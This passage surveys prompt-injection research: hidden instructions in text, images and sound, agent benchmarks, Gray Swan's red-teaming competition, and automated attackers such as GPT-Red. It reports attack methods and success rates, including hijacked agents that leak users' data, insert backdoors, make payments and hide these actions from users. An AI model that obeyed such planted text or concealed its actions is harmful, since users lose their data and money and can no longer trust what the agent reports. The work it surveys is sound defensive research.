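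Of the six models tested, GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable, with rates of 76.7% for slogans and 80.0% for political messages. The older Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet had rates of 50% and 39.5%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that better language skills make models more vulnerable. That fits Perez and Ribeiro's findings on GPT-3, but six models from two companies are not much evidence for a trend. Developers also differ in how they train models to handle outside text.

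The second experiment connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a Gmail account. A hidden instruction in a document told it to email the attacker personal details that the user had mentioned earlier in the chat. The user had authorised the email tool in advance, so Claude could send messages without asking. In 60 tests for each kind of data, a direct instruction obtained names 50% of the time and ages 66.7% of the time, but never social security or credit card numbers. Less direct wording raised the rates to 91.7% for names, 100% for ages, 20% for social security numbers and 30% for credit card numbers. If the chat already contained a legitimate request to send email, Claude sometimes emailed the attacker but left out the sensitive numbers.

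Because the model could read the text equally well in every test, these differences must come from how readily the model followed the instructions. The study did not test the same instructions in visible text, so it cannot show whether hiding them affected the model. There is little reason to expect that it would, since the model receives the same characters either way and the font changes what the user can notice. The font trick would fail against an agent that reads an image of the page, because the agent would see what the user sees.

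### Instructions in images

Many models now accept pictures as well as text. A component called an image encoder converts each picture into numbers the language model can process, so words in a photograph are processed differently from words in an email. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could read written instructions added to a picture of a tiger, and whether they would follow them. Every model tested could report the text when asked what text was on the image. When asked what the picture showed, only the larger models, including GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, followed the instructions.

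One explanation for such gaps is that models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from text. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes turning untrusted text into images as a defence, on the theory that the model can still read the text but is less likely to follow instructions in it. Newer evidence suggests that this effect is real but fragile. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) gave six models 191 sources for answering questions, each as text and as page images, with planted commands to add a marker, change the format of the answer or replace it. Images lowered the attacks' success rate on average. But when the researchers tried eight prewritten versions of the attack, most of the difference between text and images disappeared for Qwen and Gemini when the goal was to add a marker or change the format. The difference shrank less for GPT-5-nano. Many of the earlier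 failed attacks on Qwen and Gemini therefore can't have been due to illegible text.

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that hiding written instructions in images from people also made them harder for GPT-4-turbo to read. Twelve instructions in bright purple letters made the model output a chosen phrase 73–100% of the time. When the researchers shrank the letters of the eight most successful instructions, the success rate fell to 37.9% at the largest of five small sizes and to zero at the smallest. Matching the letters' color to the background gave a success rate of at most 64%. The images came without a user request that could compete with the hidden instruction, and GPT-4-turbo is an old model.

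An attacker can also avoid readable letters almost entirely. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) combined very faint text with small changes across the whole picture, shifting no colour value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They calculated the changes using openly available image encoders, then tested the pictures on commercial models whose internals they could not see. They wanted each model to include a chosen recommendation in its caption. By the stricter of the paper's two measures, this succeeded for 74% of 100 pictures with GPT-4o, 53% with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 2.5 and 7% with Claude 4.5.

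The "stricter" measure was still lenient, because an attempt counted as a success if a language model rated the output's similarity to the target sentence above 0.3. The average score was below 0.35 for every model. A second task, which gives firmer evidence, tried to make the models answer "None of the above" to questions about pictures. It succeeded 82%, 58%, 79% and 2% of the time, with average similarity scores close to those rates. Neither task involved an agent using tools, and no human viewers checked whether the changes were noticeable.

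This attack is a weaker case of hidden reading than tag characters because it relies more on an error in the model's perception than on an unexpected skill. The faint text had little effect on its own unless someone asked the model about text in the picture. Most of the effect came from patterns that push the encoder's output towards what it would produce for a picture of the target sentence.

### Instructions in sound

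The same kind of calculation works on recordings. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered 15-second clips in a way meant to resemble the natural echo of a room. They played the clips to 13 open models, together with user requests that had not been used in the calculation. Average success rates for different goals, including unauthorised use of tools, ranged from 79% to 96%. The attacks failed much more often on SpeechGPT than on the other models, apparently because it converts sound into a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens, which leaves an attacker less room for fine adjustments.

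The attacker needs access to the internals of the target model or a closely related one. Clips made on open models partly transferred to commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, causing them to misuse tools in 41–65% of trials. However, the researchers had selected clips that already worked on the open versions, so these are not success rates for a first attempt. They measured concealment by signal quality rather than by asking people to listen.

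*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did use listeners, and its attacks needed no access to the model. The study tested 11 models with simulated tools by playing a user's request at the same time as an attacker's spoken command, which was disguised in one of ten ways. Ultrasound was the most effective disguise, with an average success rate of 81.6%. This is weak evidence about the models' hearing, because the method exploits a flaw in microphones that turns the inaudible signal back into speech. Speech in a foreign language succeeded 72.4% of the time, and whispering 5.8%.

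Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's instructions most often, in 69.1% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, in 27.0%. But with no attack, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of users' requests, against 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so at least some of its apparent resistance probably came from a general difficulty carrying out requests. The results with ciphers are ambiguous in the same way. A model that is safe because of such a limitation may become less safe when its developer improves it.

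Twenty volunteers then used a Doubao smartphone while the researchers played hidden commands nearby. Few noticed the ultrasonic commands, which worked roughly 60% of the time. They often heard but did not understand the commands in dialects or foreign languages, so those commands were hidden only from people who didn't speak the language or dialect. All the volunteers came from the researchers' own laboratory and used the same model of phone.

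## Benchmarks of agents facing planted instructions

Benchmarks of agents usually plant instructions in plain language, which any current model can read, and measure whether the agent acts on them. Tests with ciphers and invisible characters, by contrast, mostly measure what a model can read.

### A simulated workplace

A benchmark is a standard set of tests that researchers can run on many models. To test an agent, the designers build software that imitates an email account, a shop's order system or a code repository, and fill it with invented people and records. They give the agent a legitimate task, such as settling a customer's complaint, and plant the attacker's text in something the agent has to read to complete the task. A program then checks the agent's tool calls, or the final state of the simulated accounts, to see whether the attack succeeded.

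A good benchmark also checks whether the agent completed the user's task. An agent that does nothing never follows a planted instruction, so an agent can have a low attack success rate just because it is incapable of doing much.

Checking actions is more reliable than judging text. A program can easily check whether the agent paid a particular account, but it is harder to check whether an email misleads its recipient, so designers usually have another language model judge that.

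### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

*InjecAgent*, which Zhan and colleagues published in 2024, was one of the first benchmarks of this kind. Its 1,054 test cases combine 17 tools that a user might need with 62 that an attacker might misuse, either to harm the user directly or to steal private data. The agent receives a prewritten tool result containing the planted instruction, rather than output from a simulated tool, and the benchmark checks whether it then calls the attacker's tool. An agent based on GPT-4 did so in 24% of cases, and nearly twice as often when the designers added wording that pressed it to obey.

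*AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, appeared the same year and used simulated accounts that change as the agent works. It has 97 user tasks, such as managing email or making bank payments, and 629 security tests that pair these tasks with an attacker's goals. The models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks against the best agents succeeded less than 25% of the time, and 8% when a separate detector looked for injections. Debenedetti and colleagues made it easy to add new tasks and attacks because they expected the original ones to become outdated.

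Both sets of results are now of mainly historical interest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that Claude models have saturated most public benchmarks of prompt injection, meaning that they score too close to the maximum for the scores to distinguish them. The statement doesn't name the benchmarks, but they probably include these two, which are among the best known. It applies only to Claude models, and some other companies' models do much worse on newer tests.

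### Attacks that change the user's own task

Most benchmarks plant a command that competes with the user's request, but an attacker may not need one. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested task tampering, in which planted text leaves the user's task in place but changes its outcome. In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. In the evidence, the buyer argues for $1,074.99. The agent issues the refund with the same tool either way, so a successful attack changes only the amount.

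The benchmark counts text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a lie about the damage would be misinformation rather than an attack, because the buyer is the proper source for that. Every user request in the benchmark specifies the right decision or the record or procedure that determines it. This rules out cases that no agent could resolve, such as whether a supplier's new bank account is genuine when the agent has no way to check. It also makes the test easier than much real work, because users rarely specify which source to trust.

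There are 90 cases, in which the agent serves as a company's internal assistant, helps maintain an open-source project or settles marketplace disputes. For each case, the researchers wrote up to six kinds of planted text that argue for the same harmful result. In the refund case, the text could concern:

- the goal, by telling the agent to issue the higher refund;
- the rules, by citing a policy that adds repair costs to refunds;
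- the consequences, by warning that a lower refund will lead to a chargeback;
- the available options, by claiming that the system cannot process a lower amount;
- the meaning of a figure, by claiming that the displayed amount leaves out a repair allowance;
- the current state, by giving the higher amount as the authorised total.

The attacks on the goal are the closest to those in earlier benchmarks.

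DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each faced 1,433 attacks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average, ranging from 11.1% against Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% against DeepSeek. False rules worked best (21.2%), followed by false options (19.0%) and false states (18.6%). Attacks on the goal succeeded 15.0% of the time, slightly more often than false consequences (13.7%) or misread figures (12.4%). Commands were therefore not especially weak against an undefended agent, but several of the defences stopped them much more reliably than they stopped false information.

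| Defence | What it does | Success of attacks on the goal | Success of false states | Success of all attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.0% | 18.6% | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as outside text | 12.7% | 18.9% | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 6.3% | 15.8% | 10.4% | 98.5% |
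| DRIFT, isolation only | Removes suspected injections from tool results | 2.4% | 12.1% | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks tool calls against a plan | 2.5% | 11.4% | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Allows only tool calls that fit a policy for the task | 12.4% | 18.1% | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Requires supporting evidence for actions that change something | 8.1% | 12.3% | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Requires values such as amounts to come from trusted fields | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

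DRIFT's isolation step often misses false information because it looks for text meant to redirect the agent. In tests with GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78–85% of the attacks on the goal but only 26–34% of the false states and misread figures. Those that got through worked about as well as they did without a defence. A wrong total looks like any other line in a dispute, so a detector has few signs of an attack to find. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues reworded all the attacks to get past a separate detector, so it doesn't seem to depend on particular wording.

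The models themselves were similarly weak at recognizing some attacks as manipulation. When Sonnet 4.5 openly rejected an attack on the goal, it identified the text as manipulation 69.2% of the time. Both Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 did this least often for false states and misread figures. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned these labels after reading the records of the agents' work.

Checking the agent's actions failed for a different reason. A tampered refund uses a tool that the task requires, and a policy written in advance often can't specify the correct amount because the agent has to find it while it works. With GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5, Progent and the full version of DRIFT together blocked only 11 of the 173 harmful calls that the agents attempted.

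CaMeL's low attack success rate is hard to interpret because agents using it completed only 13.3% of their tasks. Many attacks probably failed because the agent never reached the decision. The researchers wrote CaMeL's policies for these tasks themselves, and better ones might let agents complete more tasks. Sandwich is the simplest defence that clearly helped. It may have had an unusual advantage here, because repeating the user's request also reminds the model which source to trust.

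These rates apply only when the user's task leads the agent to the decision the attacker wants to influence. A buyer in a dispute can reasonably assume it will, knowing that somebody will have to set the refund. An outside contributor to a software project has less reason to assume this, because they cannot know what the maintainers will ask their agent to do. All five models are also much less capable than the best current ones.

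### Gray Swan's fixed attack set

Another way to make a harder benchmark is to collect attacks from people who compete to break models. The security company Gray Swan built one from its public red-teaming competitions, one of which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. The version that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5 has 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. The attacks aim at irreversible harm, such as stealing data, destroying data or making payments. The set contains 1,130 attacks that worked on several models, with duplicates removed. It is fixed, so every model faces the same attacks in the same wording.

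Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds in one attempt and the chance that they succeed within 15 attempts. The last column of this table shows 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵, which would be the chance of success within 15 attempts if all attempts were independent and had the same chance p of success.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
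| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The reported figures are lower in every case. Rounding doesn't explain this, even for Opus 5. The lowest rate that rounds to 0.2% is 0.15%, which would still give 2.2% after 15 independent attempts.

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose a model resists every attack in 98% of scenarios, while each attempt in the other 2% has a 10% chance of success. The average success rate for one attempt is 0.2%, but an attacker with 15 attempts in a random scenario succeeds only about 1.6% of the time. The extra attempts all fail in the resistant scenarios, and in the vulnerable ones several may succeed when the attacker needs only one. Differences between the attacks alone would not have this effect if the attacker picked one at random each time.

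The gap between measured success rates and those expected from independent attempts widens with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent can therefore greatly overstate a persistent attacker's chance of success against one target. The single-attempt rate still gives the right expected number of successes for a mass mailing, because that number depends only on the average rate.

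Among the other Claude models tested in July, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.8% for Fable 5. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 30.4% and 43.9% for the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards. If anything, this should have favoured Anthropic's competitors.

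### Scores for later models

By the time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan had enlarged the set to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

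Only five attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 7,124 runs, so a handful more would have changed its score considerably. The results also support the idea that scenarios differ in difficulty. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and never when it used other tools.

Opus 5 did worse on the enlarged set than it had in July. The attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 0.4% for one attempt and from 2.0% to 4.8% within 15 attempts. The new attacks may be more effective, but the testing conditions also changed. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its standard filters on, and when a filter suspects misuse for hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 may therefore have produced some of the failures counted against Opus 5.

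For Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered, and concluded that the substitution does not reduce robustness on this benchmark. That comparison is weak evidence because so few attacks succeeded and the substitutions were mostly in coding, where attacks rarely succeeded anyway. The two scores for Opus 5 do not show how much of the increase came from the new attacks.

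### Why fixed attack sets become easier

A fixed set contains attacks that worked on the models available when the attacks were written. Later models are trained differently, often to resist similar attacks, so the same wording may fail even if a slightly different version would succeed. Eventually the set stops being informative. Anthropic dropped Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases.

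Models that contestants attacked in the competitions tend to score worse, because the attacks were often tailored to them. In July, Anthropic therefore warned that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been a target, were not directly comparable with the others. Its later results, published with Fable 5.1, include only models that were not targets. This makes the ranking fairer, but every model in it faced attacks designed for other models. A real attacker can experiment on the particular assistant they want to attack, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security". Its tests with attackers that revise their methods give much higher success rates in some settings.

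Fixed sets of attacks can also overstate the danger. The Gray Swan attacks are the best from a large competition and always reach the model, whereas a typical criminal's email is weaker and may not reach it. A low attack success rate is therefore good evidence that a model resists unskilled attackers who reuse known text. The result is more conclusive when many attacks succeed, because it shows that existing attacks work on the model.

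Chu found that, as of April 2026, none of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up over several sessions, for example through an agent's memory.

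## A public competition to attack AI agents

Prize competitions pay people to revise failed attacks and try again, so they can test agents in ways that a fixed attack set cannot. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Gray Swan held over three weeks in late 2025. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents based on 13 models from nine developers.

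The competition was not fully independent of those developers. Anthropic proposed it and commented on its design, other companies helped develop the scenarios, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's authors. But the website hid the models' names behind random aliases that differed for each contestant, so contestants could not easily single out one company.

### What the attackers could see

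The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as an email account or a shop's order system, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface through screenshots and mouse clicks. Each scenario started partway through a conversation, after a user had given the agent an ordinary task. The contestant filled a gap in the last text the agent read, such as an email or a comment in a file. The agent then had one turn to respond, in which it could call several tools.

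The attacker's goal was always related to the agent's task. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In another, the agent is supposed to fix a bug, and the attacker wants it to insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the program. Such actions are harder to notice than an unrelated one, such as a bank transfer during a programming task.

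Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing anything. They knew which action they had to cause, and they could see which tools the agent had already used, though not the tools' full descriptions. A stranger attacking an agent by email would normally know none of this. Contestants could also try an attack, read the agent's reply and revise the text before submitting it for judging.

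### The two judges

Most attacks had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, for example by comparing its tool calls with the one the attacker wanted. A language model then scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and an attack had to pass every one. The response always had to avoid revealing the planted instruction or the harmful action. In some scenarios, it also had to give the user a false explanation.

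Thirty-two scenarios used both judges. Seven used only the program, so they did not require concealment, and two used only the language model. The model judge did not receive the attacker's text, which should have made it harder for contestants to manipulate the verdict. Gray Swan based the pass mark on experience from earlier competitions and did not check it against this data, so a stricter or more lenient mark might have given noticeably different rates.

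### Success rates

Contestants made 271,588 attempts, excluding exact duplicates and four pilot scenarios. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts to get their success rates, so every rough draft counts as a failure, as does any successful attack that a contestant didn't submit.

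Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, the success rate was 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. The coding scenarios came from records of real programming sessions, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may have seen similar material in their safety training. The order was different for some models; attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, succeeded more often in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%).

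An earlier Gray Swan challenge had a similar average success rate for attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports over 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, or about 3.3%. Agents may still have improved between the two competitions. The averages are not directly comparable, because the newer competition usually required concealment as well, and its contestants chose which models to spend their time on.

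Only 0.5% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants made about 12,000 attempts, so roughly 60 worked. These were enough to break the model in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The successes against Opus 4.5 were also concentrated, occurring in only 13 of the 37 scenarios. The model faced an average of about 324 attempts per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios should have had at least one success (37 × (1 − 0.995³²⁴)). The difference suggests that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others, as in Gray Swan's fixed attack set. Opus 4.5 may still be vulnerable in the other 24 scenarios, because a true success rate as high as 0.9% could plausibly produce no successes in 324 independent attempts.

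The success rate per attempt matters less if attackers can test their attacks privately. An attacker could experiment on their own account until a text works, then send only that text to other people's assistants. When Gray Swan repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. However, the repeats used the same conversation, and a text developed in one conversation may fail in another.

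### Concealment

A user who sees that an agent has done something strange may be able to cancel a payment or remove a line of code. Most products show a record of the agent's tool calls, but few people will read it on a long task, so users often see only the final answer. In about 44% of attempts, contestants explicitly told the agent to act silently or hide what it had done.

The last column of this table gives an estimate, based on the published figures, of how often agents took the harmful action regardless of what they told the user. Each estimate is the model's overall success rate divided by the share of harmful actions that also satisfied the second judge.

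| Model | Attack success rate | Harmful actions that also passed the second judge | Implied rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | about 16% |

These estimates are approximate because not every scenario used both judges, but they suggest that Opus 4.5 took the harmful action about four times as often as its headline rate implies. Attacks succeeded 2.6 times as often on Claude Haiku as on Opus, but Haiku took the harmful action only an estimated 1.5 times as often. Much of Opus's advantage came from what it told the user afterwards.

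How much that advantage helps depends on the action. A user who learns about a deleted file may be able to restore it, but learning about stolen data does not undo the theft. For attacks that cannot be undone, the last column is the better guide to the risk.

The title of Gray Swan's summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), overstates the results. For the four models in the table, between a quarter and about half of the harmful actions passed the second judge. Some of the others may still have been well hidden, because an attack could fail on a different criterion, such as the false explanation. In the rest, the user would have had some sign that something was wrong.

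### Transfer between models

If attacks work only on the model they were written for, an attacker has to start again for each product. To test whether attacks also work on other models, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran these attacks on all 13 models and on two others, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that could not process images.

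The collection included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model, and these succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten other models rarely worked on Opus 4.5. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, though 25% to 64% worked on weaker models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded 1% to 5% of the time on Opus 4.5.

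Across the whole collection, the success rate was 53% on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The 2.5% includes the attacks that had already succeeded against Opus 4.5. If at least half of those worked again, at most about 1.7% of the attacks written for other models worked on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. This is possible, but there are simpler explanations. If some attacks are stronger than others, and some models can resist stronger attacks, then an attack that beats the most robust model will usually beat the others too, whatever weakness it uses. Differences between scenarios may also explain the pattern. Attacks on Opus 4.5 could come only from scenarios in which somebody had beaten it, and those may have been easier on every model, whereas attacks on the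 weakest models came from nearly all the scenarios. Comparing transfer rates within the same scenarios would help to separate these explanations.

Whatever the cause, an attacker who practises only on a freely available model will probably find little that works on the most resistant models, while someone who breaks one of the most resistant models has a good chance of breaking many other products. Because of this asymmetry, Gray Swan published only 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen and had not transferred to any closed model. It shared the rest only with developers and government institutes.

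In an earlier talk about the previous challenge, Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gave a transfer rate of 15–50% between models.

Some attacks also transferred between tasks. One contestant's group of 63 nearly identical texts, which presented the conversation as a simulation with special rules, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Blocking this wording would not have helped much, because no single kind of attack dominated. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 overlapping categories, including forged messages, false claims of authority, invented justifications and appeals to urgency. The most successful category had a success rate of 4.3%, and most of the others were between 3% and 4%.

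One of these categories, encoding the text or hiding it from people, succeeded in 3.4% of 24,829 attempts, close to the average. Hiding an instruction therefore seems to have barely reduced its chance of success, though contestants may have used this method mainly where they expected it to work.

### Capability and resistance

Perez and Ribeiro's results on GPT-3 suggested that more capable models might be easier to attack, but such models might also be better at recognising an attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to be slightly more resistant, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3).

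With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which includes a strong protective effect, no effect and a mild harmful one. Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

Within a family, the stronger model usually resisted attacks better. Opus 4.5 was more resistant than Sonnet 4.5, which was more resistant than Haiku 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more resistant than the less capable Nova 1 Premier. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which was included only in the transfer tests, and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But newer models have often had more safety training as well as being more capable, so these comparisons cannot separate the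 two effects. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also concludes that more capable models were not always more resistant. CAISI helped with the analysis of the competition, so this is not independent confirmation.

Newer tests also suggest that training matters more than general ability. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection ran one fixed attack on 11 models in simulated workplaces. On one of the two benchmarks, nine of the models completed 77% to 85% of their tasks without an attack, but the attack's success rate against those nine ranged from zero to 45.4%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and its successor, V4.1 Flash, completed almost the same share of tasks, but the attack worked 10.0% of the time on the first and never on the second. These tests used only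 one attack and a narrow measure of capability, but the differences in attack success are hard to explain by ability alone.

Specialised training may even reduce a model's resistance to attack. *CT0* (2026) reused 89 of the attacks published by Gray Swan to compare a model specialised in cybersecurity with a small general-purpose model. The specialised model requested the attacker's chosen tool more often, and still did so in 10 of the 89 cases after a filter was added. The test counted only tool requests in the first reply, and the published attacks are an unusual selection because none had worked on closed models.

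The ranking of models within a family can also depend on the test. Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, resisted Gray Swan's fixed attacks better than the two smaller versions, Terra and Luna. But it did worst in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, though these differences are small.

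### How far the rates apply

The competition probably overstates an ordinary criminal's chance of success, because contestants knew so much about the conversation and the target. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability in a single turn for this reason. The rates are not a true upper bound, however, since better attackers or more attempts could have found attacks that these contestants missed. Gray Swan now trains an automated attacker partly on techniques from the Arena. The competition also left out attacks that unfold over several turns.

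The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on what a small group tried. The published confidence intervals for the three settings are each less than 0.4 percentage points wide, which is probably too narrow because many attempts were variations on one person's idea. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. Large differences between models' success rates, such as the one between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are therefore unlikely to be due to effort alone.

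The models also ran in an unusual configuration, because Gray Swan asked developers to switch off additional filters and turned off step-by-step reasoning for every model except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning may make models somewhat harder to attack. In the transfer tests, attacks on Kimi K2 worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. But that is only one model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the competition despite using reasoning. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested, so the exact rates are now less useful than the findings about transfer and concealment, which later rounds could check.

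### Later rounds

Gray Swan has repeated the Arena several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. No public account of these rounds seems to be as detailed as the one for 2025.

The largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, began on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the competition offered $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Contestants attacked agents in the software that companies use for their real products, and models on the public site now run with safeguards. The results should therefore be closer to the risk that users face, but they will be hard to compare with the 2025 rates. Gray Swan does not appear to have published any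 results yet.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, when the best contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. He said fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. If success rates fall in later rounds, a shortage of skilled attackers may be part of the reason.

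## Automated attackers and the developers' own tests

Competitions take months to organise, and they produce far fewer attacks than a developer could use to train a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also test their agents with automated attackers, which are language models or other programs that write an injection, check the agent's response, and try again. Some of the most encouraging results on prompt injection come from these tests, but these results are hard to interpret because the company that publishes a score usually also chose the scenarios and the attacker.

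### Training an attacker by self-play

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used this method to train an attacker against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker could send a draft attack to a simulator, read how the browser agent would have reasoned and acted, and revise the draft before submitting it. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent found a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming.

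GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, learned through self-play, meaning that the attacker and the models it attacks train at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the steps of each round:

1. The software picks an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing a program, and a defending model to do it. It also gives the attacker a harmful goal, such as stealing a password.
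2. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the text it is allowed to change, which is a single tool result or a few unprotected files. It can test drafts on the defender.
3. The attacker submits a final version. If the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider could not reach, it earns nothing.
4. The defender reads the planted text and continues its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it cannot do well by doing nothing.
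5. Training updates both models.

Once the defenders learn to resist a strategy, it stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. Wallace and colleagues saw this as a series of dips in the attacker's success rate during training. The attacker first used crude commands to ignore earlier instructions, and later learned to write text that imitated the agent's own private reasoning, which the agent then treated as something it had already decided. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently discovered the same weakness, which fits their finding that the style of a text can affect a model more than the marker around it does.

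In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against a varied group of models. In an experiment with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

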